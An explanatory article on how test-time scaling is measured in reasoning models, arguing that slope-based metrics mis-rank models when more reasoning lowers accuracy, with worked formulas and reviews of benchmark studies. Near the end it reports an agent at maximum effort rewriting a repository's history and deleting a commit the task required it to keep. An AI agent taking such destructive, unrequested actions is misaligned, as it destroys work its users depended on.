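# Why slope-based metrics fail when more reasoning lowers a model's accuracy

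## Thinking budgets and the curve of accuracy against tokens

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working before it answers. Users can make it write more or less, and accuracy on difficult questions usually rises when it writes more. Researchers use the term "test-time scaling" for both changing how much computation a model spends on answering and the resulting change in performance. A common score for test-time scaling is the slope, the accuracy gained per extra token of working. The slope is a sensible measure while accuracy rises. But when extra reasoning lowers accuracy, the slope can rank the more wasteful of two models higher, and it can be positive for a model whose accuracy falls at the largest token counts.

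### Reasoning models and thinking tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Thinking tokens are the ones a reasoning model writes before its answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, a single problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Researchers measure computation by counting these tokens. The count is a rough measure, since a token from a large model takes more computation to produce than one from a small model, but *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), a study of effort settings, describes it as standard in this literature.

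Thinking tokens help because many problems cannot be solved in a single step. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2025) contrasts immediate pattern matching with deliberation, in which each step can use the results of earlier ones. Longer reasoning also gives the model a chance to catch mistakes. In an example from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025), a model counts the letter "r" in "raspberry", gets two, and is about to stop. When made to continue, it rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

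### How researchers vary the budget

The budget is the amount of thinking that a user requests or allows. There are several ways to change it, and not all of them affect a model in the same way.

The bluntest thinking budget is a hard cap on tokens. In its simplest form, the software stops the model at the limit, whether or not it has given an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school math problems under caps of different sizes. Accuracy was 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. Over the same range, the share of responses that hit the cap fell from 100% to 0.2%. Accuracy rose because fewer responses were cut off, not because the model got better at math. Researchers can also apply caps to outputs they already have. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) does this for six models that averaged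 between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens without an effective limit, and reports that accuracy dropped substantially as the cap tightened.

A gentler cap ends the thinking but still gets an answer. Muennighoff and colleagues insert the marker that closes the thinking stage, so the model has to give its best current guess. To extend the thinking instead, they suppress that marker when the model tries to stop and append the word "Wait", which usually leads the model to go back over its work. They call both interventions budget forcing. With "Wait", their model s1-32B solved two more of the 30 competition math problems in AIME24, raising its accuracy from 50% to 57%. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and adding too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

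*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) argues that capping a model's reasoning and adding "Wait" measure different things, although they share a name. A cap shortens reasoning below the length the model would have chosen. Tighter caps force premature answers on more questions, so accuracy falls, and the plot appears to show that thinking longer helps. Only "Wait" extends reasoning past the model's own stopping point, and Wu found inconsistent results when using it. A rising curve made entirely with caps is therefore weak evidence that a model would gain from thinking longer than it normally does.

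Commercial models mostly offer effort levels. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have three (low, medium and high), which a developer selects with one sentence in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Newer models have more levels, up to "max". These settings guide the model, but it still decides how much to write. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude models skip thinking on simple tasks at low effort and always think at maximum effort, so the effort level affects how often a model thinks as well as for how long. Older Claude models also accept a token budget, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as "a target rather than a strict cap", and models from Claude 4.7 onward reject it.

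Some models let the user switch thinking off, and turning it on can raise accuracy more than any later increase in the budget. *ReasonLab* (2026), an evaluation on multiple-choice questions, found that switching reasoning on added 12.74 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the budget eightfold from there, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, added only 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families. But the option to switch thinking off is disappearing from some of the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 among the models whose thinking users cannot disable, so nobody can measure these models' accuracy with thinking off.

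Finally, a user can ask for a certain length in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues tried asking for a maximum number of tokens, a maximum number of steps, and short or long thinking in general. Their model could not count its tokens reliably. When asked for fewer steps, it wrote longer ones and used about as many tokens as before. Verma found a similar failure in Qwen3-8B, which used 433 thinking tokens on average when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024.

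It is better to plot accuracy against the tokens a model used than against the tokens it was allowed, because the two can differ widely. In the *ReasonLab* experiments, models at the medium setting used just 7% to 20% of their allowance. Plotting the allowance would have overstated their computation several times over.

### One long chain or many answers

All of these methods lengthen or shorten a single chain of reasoning. Researchers call this sequential scaling, because later steps depend on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, the model answers the same question many times independently, and a rule such as a majority vote picks the final answer. (Some systems mix the two by searching over partly finished solutions.)

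Studies disagree about whether sequential or parallel reasoning makes better use of a fixed number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) found that sequential reasoning did better in 95.6% of configurations at equal token budgets. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel chains gave about 22% more accuracy than one chain extended with "Wait". The results may differ partly because the papers define sequential reasoning differently, since Sharma and Chopra had the model refine earlier attempts and the other paper extended a single attempt.

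It is risky to put both kinds on one axis and read the result as the effect of "more compute". *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on programming tasks. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples gained 31 outcomes over a single attempt and lost none. A protocol with twice that allowance, in which the model wrote three programs and then judged them itself, scored 8.6 points below the single attempt. Much of that loss came from judging stages that returned no usable choice. When the researchers used the first available program in those cases, the protocol scored 3.6 points above the single attempt. The two protocols differed in method as well as in the amount of computation.

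Slope metrics and criticisms of them mainly concern the sequential case, where further reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The curves discussed below are for sequential reasoning unless a vote is mentioned.

### A small scaling curve

A scaling curve plots accuracy on a fixed benchmark against the average number of thinking tokens used at each budget. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions and a model answers each one four times at each of three budgets (low, medium and high), giving 40 answers per budget.

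| Budget | Average thinking tokens | Correct answers in each run of ten | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 6, 5, 7, 6 | 60% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 8, 9, 8, 7 | 80% |
| High | 4,000 | 7, 8, 6, 7 | 70% |

Each row gives one point on the curve. For a benchmark of *N* questions and *K* runs, the accuracy *A* and token use *T* at budget *b* are

$$A(b)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{ik}(b), \qquad T(b)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_{ik}(b),$$

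where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the number of thinking tokens in that answer. The repeated runs are there because reasoning models usually pick their words partly at random, so both accuracy and length vary from one run to the next. In the invented data, the second run at high effort got eight questions right, as many as the first run at medium effort. An experimenter who had only those two runs would have seen no difference between the budgets.

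Real curves often have just as few points. OpenAI plotted its two gpt-oss models on competition math and on PhD-level science questions with one point each for low, medium and high effort. (Its horizontal axis counts the tokens of the answer along with those of the reasoning.)

The invented curve rises by 20 points and then falls by 10. This fall is negative scaling, where accuracy is lower at a larger budget than at a smaller one. Some papers call it inverse scaling. Medium effort is the peak budget, the one with the highest measured accuracy.

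Average accuracy can hide many changes on individual questions. The next table shows the result for each of the ten questions in the first run at each budget.

| Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7, 8 | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right |

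A positive flip is a question that the model gets wrong at a smaller budget and right at a larger one, and a negative flip is the reverse. Going from low to medium effort produces three positive flips (questions 7, 8 and 9) and one negative flip (question 6), a net gain of two correct answers. Going from medium to high produces one positive flip (question 10) and two negative flips (questions 5 and 9), a net loss of one. Question 9 flips both ways, and Wu documents a real case of this. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model first chose 9.11, corrected itself after one "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after another.

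Yang and colleagues write this bookkeeping as an identity. They use it for answers that a model revises, but it holds for any two budgets. Let *p* be the accuracy at the smaller budget, *r* the share of wrong answers that become right, and *d* the share of right answers that become wrong. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d.$$

At medium effort, the model's accuracy *p* was 0.8. At high effort, it corrected one of its two errors (*r* = 0.5) but changed two of its eight correct answers to wrong ones (*d* = 0.25), so accuracy changed by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.1. Accuracy fell even though *r* was twice *d*, because the model started with four times as many correct answers as errors. The higher a model's starting accuracy, the lower the rate of negative flips needed to cancel its gains.

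The last quantity is the token ratio, the tokens used at the larger budget divided by the tokens used at the smaller one. From medium to high effort, it is 4,000 divided by 2,000, or 2. The ratio can be quite different for individual questions. For example, the model answered question 5 correctly at medium effort but incorrectly at high effort. If it used 1,500 tokens at medium and 6,000 at high, the ratio for that question is 4.

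### Why the curve need not rise

Some papers assume that accuracy grows with the token budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a theoretical paper on token budgets, assumes that accuracy strictly increases with the cap because "more room cannot hurt", since a model with a larger allowance can always produce the same shorter chain. This is nearly right if the model does not know about the cap and the grader counts only finished answers. A higher cap then leaves every finished answer unchanged and lets others finish, so expected accuracy cannot fall.

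The argument does not apply to the other methods. A model at high effort could write the same short chain it would have written at medium effort, but nothing makes it do so. Adding "Wait" prolongs the reasoning after the model has settled on an answer, which may have been correct. Even a cap that forces a guess can produce a falling curve if the early guess is right and the finished reasoning ends up wrong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines scaling as the way performance varies with budget and states that performance need not rise.

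Accuracy often rises as a model reasons for more tokens. *Mid-Think* (2026) describes an experiment that kept only the first part of each chain of reasoning, and accuracy rose steadily with the fraction kept. But measured accuracy also falls with more reasoning on some tasks and at some budgets.

### Why anyone wants a single number

People generally use scaling curves to make one of two decisions. The first is which model to prefer. Accuracy alone does not settle this, because two models can reach the same score with very different numbers of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Comparing whole curves by eye is also awkward when there are twenty models and the curves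 cross. *ARISE* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that curves are intuitive but not precise enough for a rigorous comparison.

The second decision is how large a thinking budget to give a deployed model. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) recommends starting at medium or high effort on a sample of representative questions, measuring what the next level adds, and moving up only if the gain justifies the extra tokens and delay. This requires knowing the change in accuracy at each step along the curve, so a single score for the whole curve may not help much.

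A curve can be summarized as a single number in several ways. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, discusses reporting the score at which the curve levels off, or the smallest budget that reaches a chosen score. The invented curve never levels off, so the first measure can't be used. The second gives about 1,500 tokens for a score of 70%, assuming a straight line between the low and medium points. Muennighoff and colleagues used a third measure, the average of the slopes between points on the curve.

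## How slope metrics reduce the curve to one number

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced this average in January 2025 as one of three metrics for comparing methods of varying the budget. They tested each method by running their model, s1-32B, on the same benchmark several times with different budgets. In their notation, *a* is the average number of thinking tokens in a run and *f*(*a*) is that run's accuracy.

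### Control, Scaling and Performance

Control is the share of runs in which token use stayed within preset limits, usually just an upper limit. For example, the researchers asked the model to think for at most 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. It used between 7,108 and 8,263 tokens in all five runs and stayed within only the two largest limits, so Control was 40%.

Performance is the highest accuracy a method reached in any run, however many tokens it took. A curve can rise forever without passing 60%, so Muennighoff and colleagues are wrong to claim that a method whose accuracy keeps rising will reach 100% in the limit.

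Scaling is the slope metric. It takes every pair of runs, divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in tokens, and averages the results. For *n* runs,

$$\text{Scaling}=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}.$$

According to the paper, Scaling "must be positive for useful methods and larger is better". Because "scaling" also has a broader meaning, "pairwise slope" is a clearer name for this metric.

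The invented curve from the previous section has accuracies of 60%, 80% and 70% at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Its three pairs have slopes of 20 (low to medium), −5 (medium to high) and 3.3 (low to high) percentage points per 1,000 tokens. The pairwise slope is their mean, 6.1. The average slope of the line that joins the points is the total rise divided by the total increase in tokens, which is 3.3. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the metric as this average slope, but the two are different quantities.

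### The comparison on AIME24

The researchers compared seven methods on the 30 problems of AIME24. Three are the prompt instructions from the previous section, which the paper calls token-conditional, step-conditional and class-conditional control (the classes are short and long thinking). Another method, rejection sampling, generates answers repeatedly until one is short enough.

| Method | Control | Scaling | Best accuracy | Runs |
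|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% | 5 |
| Token-conditional control | 40% | −24 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token-conditional control with budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Step-conditional control | 60% | 3 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Step-conditional control with budget forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Class-conditional control | 50% | 25 | 36.7% | 2 |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | −35 | 40.0% | 5 |

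Muennighoff and colleagues chose budget forcing, which had perfect control and the best accuracy. If they had used slope alone, they would have chosen class-conditional control, whose best accuracy tied for the lowest in the table. Its slope comes from two runs. The model solved 9 problems with 8,033 tokens when asked to think briefly, and 11 with 9,651 tokens when asked to think at length. With neither instruction, it solved 15 with 6,109 tokens. Adding that run as a third point would make the pairwise slope negative, at about −3.3 points per 1,000 tokens.

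Rejection sampling selects chains by length, and short chains tend to be the ones that went well from the start, so its strongly negative score is not evidence that extra tokens lowered accuracy.

The paper does not state the unit of the Scaling column, and no single unit fits the data in its appendix. Applying the formula to those data gives 4.1 points per 1,000 tokens for class-conditional control, 6.7 for token-conditional control with budget forcing, and −4.8 for token-conditional control alone. The published values are 25, 13 and −24. The signs agree, but the published values are about six, two and five times as large in magnitude. The order also differs, since class-conditional control is steepest in the published values and token-conditional control with budget forcing is steepest in the recalculated ones. The signs in this column are therefore more reliable than the sizes.

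### The least-squares slope is a weighted average

A more familiar way to get one slope from several points is to fit a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) does this for accuracy plotted against the size of an arithmetic problem, and the same calculation works for tokens. With $\bar a$ for the mean number of tokens and $\bar f$ for the mean accuracy over the *n* runs, the least-squares slope is

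$$\beta=\frac{\sum_a (a-\bar a)\,(f(a)-\bar f)}{\sum_a (a-\bar a)^2}.$$

This formula does not mention pairs, but it is also an average of the pairwise slopes. To see this, write $u_a=a-\bar a$ and $v_a=f(a)-\bar f$, and add up the product of the two differences over all pairs:

$$\sum_{a<b}(b-a)\,(f(b)-f(a))=\sum_{a<b}(u_b-u_a)(v_b-v_a).$$

Multiplying out gives terms such as $u_a v_a$, from a single run, and terms such as $u_a v_b$, from two different runs. Each run belongs to *n* − 1 pairs, so the single-run terms add up to $(n-1)\sum_a u_a v_a$. The deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the mixed terms, which carry a minus sign, contribute one more $\sum_a u_a v_a$. The total is $n\sum_a u_a v_a$, or *n* times the numerator of β. The same argument with tokens in place of accuracy shows that the squared token gaps add up to *n* times the denominator. Dividing one by the other gives

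$$\beta=\frac{\sum_{a<b}(b-a)^2\cdot\dfrac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}}{\sum_{a<b}(b-a)^2}.$$

The least-squares slope is the average of the pairwise slopes weighted by the squared token gap, while the s1 metric weights every pair equally. In the invented curve, the gaps are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, so the relative weights are 1, 4 and 9. The least-squares slope is therefore (1 × 20 − 4 × 5 + 9 × 3.3) / 14, or 2.1 points per 1,000 tokens, about a third of the s1 metric's value for the same three points.

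Equal weighting makes the pairwise slope very sensitive to runs that happen to use similar numbers of tokens. Two of the five runs of token-conditional control used 7,108 and 7,158 tokens and differed by one correct answer. One answer in 30 is 3.3 percentage points, and over a gap of 50 tokens this becomes a slope of −67 points per 1,000 tokens. The other nine pairs average about +2, so this one pair is responsible for the negative score of −4.8. In the least-squares slope it has only 0.05% of the weight. (That slope is still negative, but closer to zero, at −1.5.)

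Discounting close pairs makes statistical sense. If every run's accuracy has the same amount of random error, the error in a pair's slope is inversely proportional to the gap, so weighting pairs by the squared gap gives the noisiest ones the least influence.

But least squares gives too much weight to the largest budget when researchers double the budget from one run to the next, as they often do. With budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, the four pairs that include the largest budget have 85% of the weight in the least-squares slope, compared with 40% in the pairwise slope. The pair with the two smallest budgets has 0.1%, compared with 10%. On a curve that bends, the least-squares slope mostly reflects what happens at the largest budget, while the first few steps have more influence on the pairwise slope, so the two can have opposite signs.

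### Medians, doublings and elasticities

Another remedy for wild pairs is to take the median of the pairwise slopes instead of the mean, because one extreme slope has little effect on a median. Statisticians call this median the Theil–Sen estimator, after Henri Theil and Pranab K. Sen, who published papers on it in 1950 and 1968. For the invented curve, it is 3.3 points per 1,000 tokens.

All of these scores measure the gain per token, which depends heavily on the range of budgets tested. Suppose a model gains 5 points every time its tokens double. Between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, its slope is 5 points per 1,000 tokens. Between 16,000 and 32,000, it is 0.3. Two researchers who tested the same model over these two ranges would report very different slopes. They would agree if they fitted the line to the logarithm of the token count, which gives the slope per doubling:

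$$f(a)\approx \alpha+\beta\log_2 a.$$

METR notes that many papers on test-time scaling claim roughly this log-linear pattern. It also describes elasticity, a measure from economics that takes logarithms on both axes. Elasticity is the percentage change in accuracy for a 1% change in tokens, and it is constant if accuracy follows a power law, $f(a)=c\,a^{\varepsilon}$. With an elasticity ε of 0.1, doubling the tokens multiplies accuracy by 2<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.07. Neither pattern can continue forever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and METR cautions that there may be no consistent relationship.

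The choice among these variants can change which model ranks higher. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, tested three versions of a small Qwen model on 1,319 grade-school math problems. They left one unchanged, fine-tuned another on long worked solutions, and gave a third further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short answers. Each version got 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 thinking steps of up to 256 tokens.

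| Thinking steps | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 43% |
| 2 | 42% | 43% | 58% |
| 4 | 50% | 54% | 65% |
| 8 | 53% | 62% | 66% |
| 16 | 52% | 62% | 67% |

Tarunokusumo and Cunha report the pairwise slope, and calculating it from the accuracies above gives exactly their values. The other scores in the next table are calculated from the same accuracies.

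| Score | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise slope (points per step) | 2.77 | 3.73 | 3.32 |
| Least-squares slope (points per step) | 1.02 | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| Median pairwise slope (points per step) | 1.58 | 2.58 | 1.47 |
| Slope per doubling (points) | 5.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Elasticity | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The fine-tuned model ranks first on every score, although the reinforcement-learning model was more accurate at every number of steps. On the median and the elasticity, the reinforcement-learning model ranks below the original, which it beat by 11 to 16 points throughout. Its elasticity is lower because elasticity measures relative gains, and the same gain in points is a smaller percentage of a higher starting accuracy.

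The slope also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Tarunokusumo and Cunha calculated their slopes from the thinking budget they allowed, whereas the s1 formula uses the number of tokens a model generated. Their fine-tuned model averaged 638 tokens per problem with one step, compared with 268 for the reinforcement-learning model (both counts include the answer). The pairwise slope calculated from tokens generated is 16.1 points per 1,000 tokens for the original model, 16.5 for the fine-tuned model and 24.0 for the reinforcement-learning model, so the most accurate model now also has the steepest slope.

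### What a slope gets right when accuracy rises

Despite these complications, the pairwise slope has become a standard metric. The survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Muennighoff co-authored, names it as the measure of how well a method turns extra computation into accuracy, alongside the scaling curves themselves. Yin and colleagues criticize it but also report it as a baseline for 22 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the steepest slope on all four of their math, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

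Yin and colleagues also accept that the slope works as intended when accuracy rises. Suppose two models both score 60% with 1,000 tokens, and one reaches 80% with 2,000 tokens while the other needs 3,000. Their slopes are 20 and 10 points per 1,000 tokens, so the model that uses fewer tokens gets the higher score.

The comparison in this example is fair because both models start from the same point. Adding 20 points to every accuracy on a curve leaves its slope per token unchanged, so the slope doesn't measure how accurate a model is. The slope can also be lower for a model that starts strong, since one that begins at 90% can gain at most 10 points. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* warns that unequal baselines and accuracies near 0% or 100% can affect the size of its slopes. It therefore leaves out the range where several curves flatten near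 zero and interprets the slopes together with the full curves.

Rising curves are common, even at very large budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of millions of tokens per attempt. Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, on FrontierMath and on two other benchmarks. But the study's design partly guarantees a rising curve. In one of its two main conditions, the model learned whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. Further reasoning therefore could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Most users have no such signal for when to stop the model.

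## Where more reasoning has been found to lower accuracy

More reasoning can lower a model's accuracy when nothing stops the model at its first correct answer. Some published accuracy curves fall from the smallest reasoning budget onward, others rise to a peak and then fall, and many more level off without falling. A little noise can make a plateau look like a decline, so the size of a fall and the number of questions tested matter as much as its direction.

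### Easy questions with distracting details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest falls in accuracy, on tasks they designed to cause such falls. They tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The simplest task is counting. Each question mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five pieces of irrelevant material (distractors), and asks how many objects there are. The answer is always two. In one set of 2,500 questions, the distractors are mathematical, such as a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that the fruits are two particular varieties. In another set of 2,500, they are Python code. Each set has 500 questions for each number of distractors.

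With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of these questions correctly. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% on the mathematical set and about 80% on the Python set. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell more steeply, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest on questions with five mathematical distractors. When the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for more reasoning, its accuracy barely changed on the mathematical set and rose on the Python set.

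The models' written reasoning suggests why accuracy fell. It often started with the distractors, moved to the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and ended with a wrong answer. Familiar wording could also mislead the models. Another 812 questions imitate famous paradoxes, including one that gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with more reasoning, and often wrote that the question resembled a known paradox. Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, probably because it made the paradox harder to recognize.

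Irrelevant text alone does not always lower accuracy much. When the distractors were about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy dropped by at most about two points.

In another task, which uses real data, the models had to predict the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions tracked study time less closely and sleep and stress more closely, and its errors grew. When the prompt included the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students, only o3-mini still got worse as it reasoned for longer.

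Gema and colleagues call a trend inverse only if accuracy falls by more than 2 percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For the grades, the threshold is a change of 0.05 in the root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of an error. A change above the threshold with overlapping intervals counts as noisy, and a change below it counts as flat. This rule is strict, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

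### Imposed budgets and natural lengths

Whether accuracy rises or falls with more reasoning can depend on how researchers obtain the longer answers. Gema and colleagues used two methods, and in the first they imposed a length. They told the Claude and open-weight models to use all of a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and set the o-series models to low, medium or high effort.

In the second method, each model chose how long its answers would be. The researchers collected five answers to every question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question appears once at each rank, so the longer answers do not come from a harder set of questions.

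The choice of method matters most for the study's 200 logic puzzles, which give clues for working out, for example, which position a designer occupies. The largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve by the most direct route, well within the models' limit of 16,000. The next table counts how many of the nine models had accuracy that fell, rose or did neither under the paper's rule. The row for grades covers prompts without example students.

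| Task | Imposed: fell | Imposed: rose | Imposed: flat or noisy | Natural: fell | Natural: rose | Natural: flat or noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Predicting grades | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

When reasoning lengths were imposed, accuracy on the logic puzzles rose with longer reasoning for four models (the three Claude models and o3-mini) and clearly fell for none. It fell for all nine models when lengths were natural. Across the four tasks, accuracy fell in 10 cases and rose in 11 with imposed lengths, compared with 20 falls and no rises with natural lengths.

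The natural results do not show what would happen if a user raised the budget. A model may write a long answer because it is already struggling, and the longest answers to the logic puzzles often tried one hypothesis after another and second-guessed sound deductions. Selection can mislead in other ways too. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) attributes a fall in accuracy among unfinished chains to a change in which chains were still running. The imposed results are more relevant to someone choosing a budget, and they are far more mixed.

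The results with imposed reasoning budgets also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers told the models that they did not need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on the counting questions with mathematical distractors as the budget grew. But o3-mini's accuracy on the logic puzzles, which had risen with the budget under the original wording, now fell with it.

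A single label for each trend can also hide the shape of the curve. Under imposed budgets, Opus 4's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose, fell and then recovered, but the paper's summary table records this as a rise. For DeepSeek R1 on the same puzzles, the main text describes a pronounced fall, while the summary table lists the trend as noisy.

### Peaks and plateaus

Clear cases of accuracy rising and then falling are harder to find. In one, o3's accuracy at natural lengths peaked and then declined on Python counting questions with more than two distractors. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, may be another. Accuracy on that exam reportedly peaks at 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, the budget McFadyen and colleagues gave their models.

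Plateaus are much more common, particularly on easy questions. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, and GPT-5 scored 97% at medium and high. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its best score, 90%, with the smallest budget tested, 128 tokens. The paper argues that models often degrade beyond 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by only one point, from 93% to 92%. Gema and colleagues' rule would count that curve as flat. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) also found almost no change in accuracy from 256 thinking tokens upward on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH-500.

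A curve can also be flat because a task is too hard in a way that reasoning does not fix. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems that people solve far more reliably. GPT-5.5 solved two problems (2.4%) with no reasoning and nine (10.6%) at "xhigh", an effort level above high, which cost nearly 100 times as much. Spending 31 times as much per problem on Claude Fable 5 did not make it more accurate. The paper's explanation is that the models fail to get the right evidence from the image.

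Between these extremes, a curve may rise for several steps before it levels off. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine. They answered 330 forecasting questions about real events, and could revise their forecasts as news articles from January to March 2026 arrived day by day. The study ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort levels. Its accuracy rose up to high effort, and xhigh added nothing. The best agent in the study got only about 25% of the questions right, so GPT-5.5 did not level off for lack of room to improve.

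### Agents and newer models

The evidence that more reasoning effort makes agents less accurate is weaker than some summaries suggest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its abstract reports "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the body of the paper reports that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. That count includes ties, so it does not establish that accuracy fell in most comparisons.

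These comparisons also provide little evidence about long reasoning. They cover four models with two settings each. For the three Claude models, the settings were no reasoning and "high", which allowed only 4,096 tokens. Two points per curve are too few to show whether accuracy fell steadily or peaked in between.

Some of the leaderboard's accuracy figures are unreliable too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the leaderboard's results on TAU-bench Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The benchmark grades an attempt only if the conversation formally ends, and the leaderboard's general-purpose agent often finished without formally ending it. Only 51% of the agent's attempts were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded every attempt, the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. The leaderboard's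 maintainers reproduced the error and now mark the affected scores as a lower bound. Differences in accuracy between effort levels on this benchmark could therefore partly reflect how often the agent formally ended the conversation at each level.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels task by task for eight newer models. The most striking fall in accuracy was on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once at each level, however, and if all 13 changed tasks had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would still occur 58% of the time. In a separate test with four runs, the researchers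 found reversals at rates comparable to chance, so they do not claim that higher effort systematically lowered accuracy. They conclude that higher effort helps on average.

Their task-by-task comparison also shows that a rising average can hide tasks that a model solves at lower effort but fails at higher effort. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight model Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. It gained 21 and lost five, failing all four of its attempts at each of those five. On a Terminal-Bench task that involved cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level but failed at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to keep.

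Results from November 2026 are similarly uneven. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 minutes to repair deliberately damaged neural networks and measured how much of the lost performance they recovered. It tested seven models at different effort levels on nine of the benchmark's 42 problems, usually with two attempts at each.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
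|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26% | 32% | 35% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 12% | 20% | 24% |
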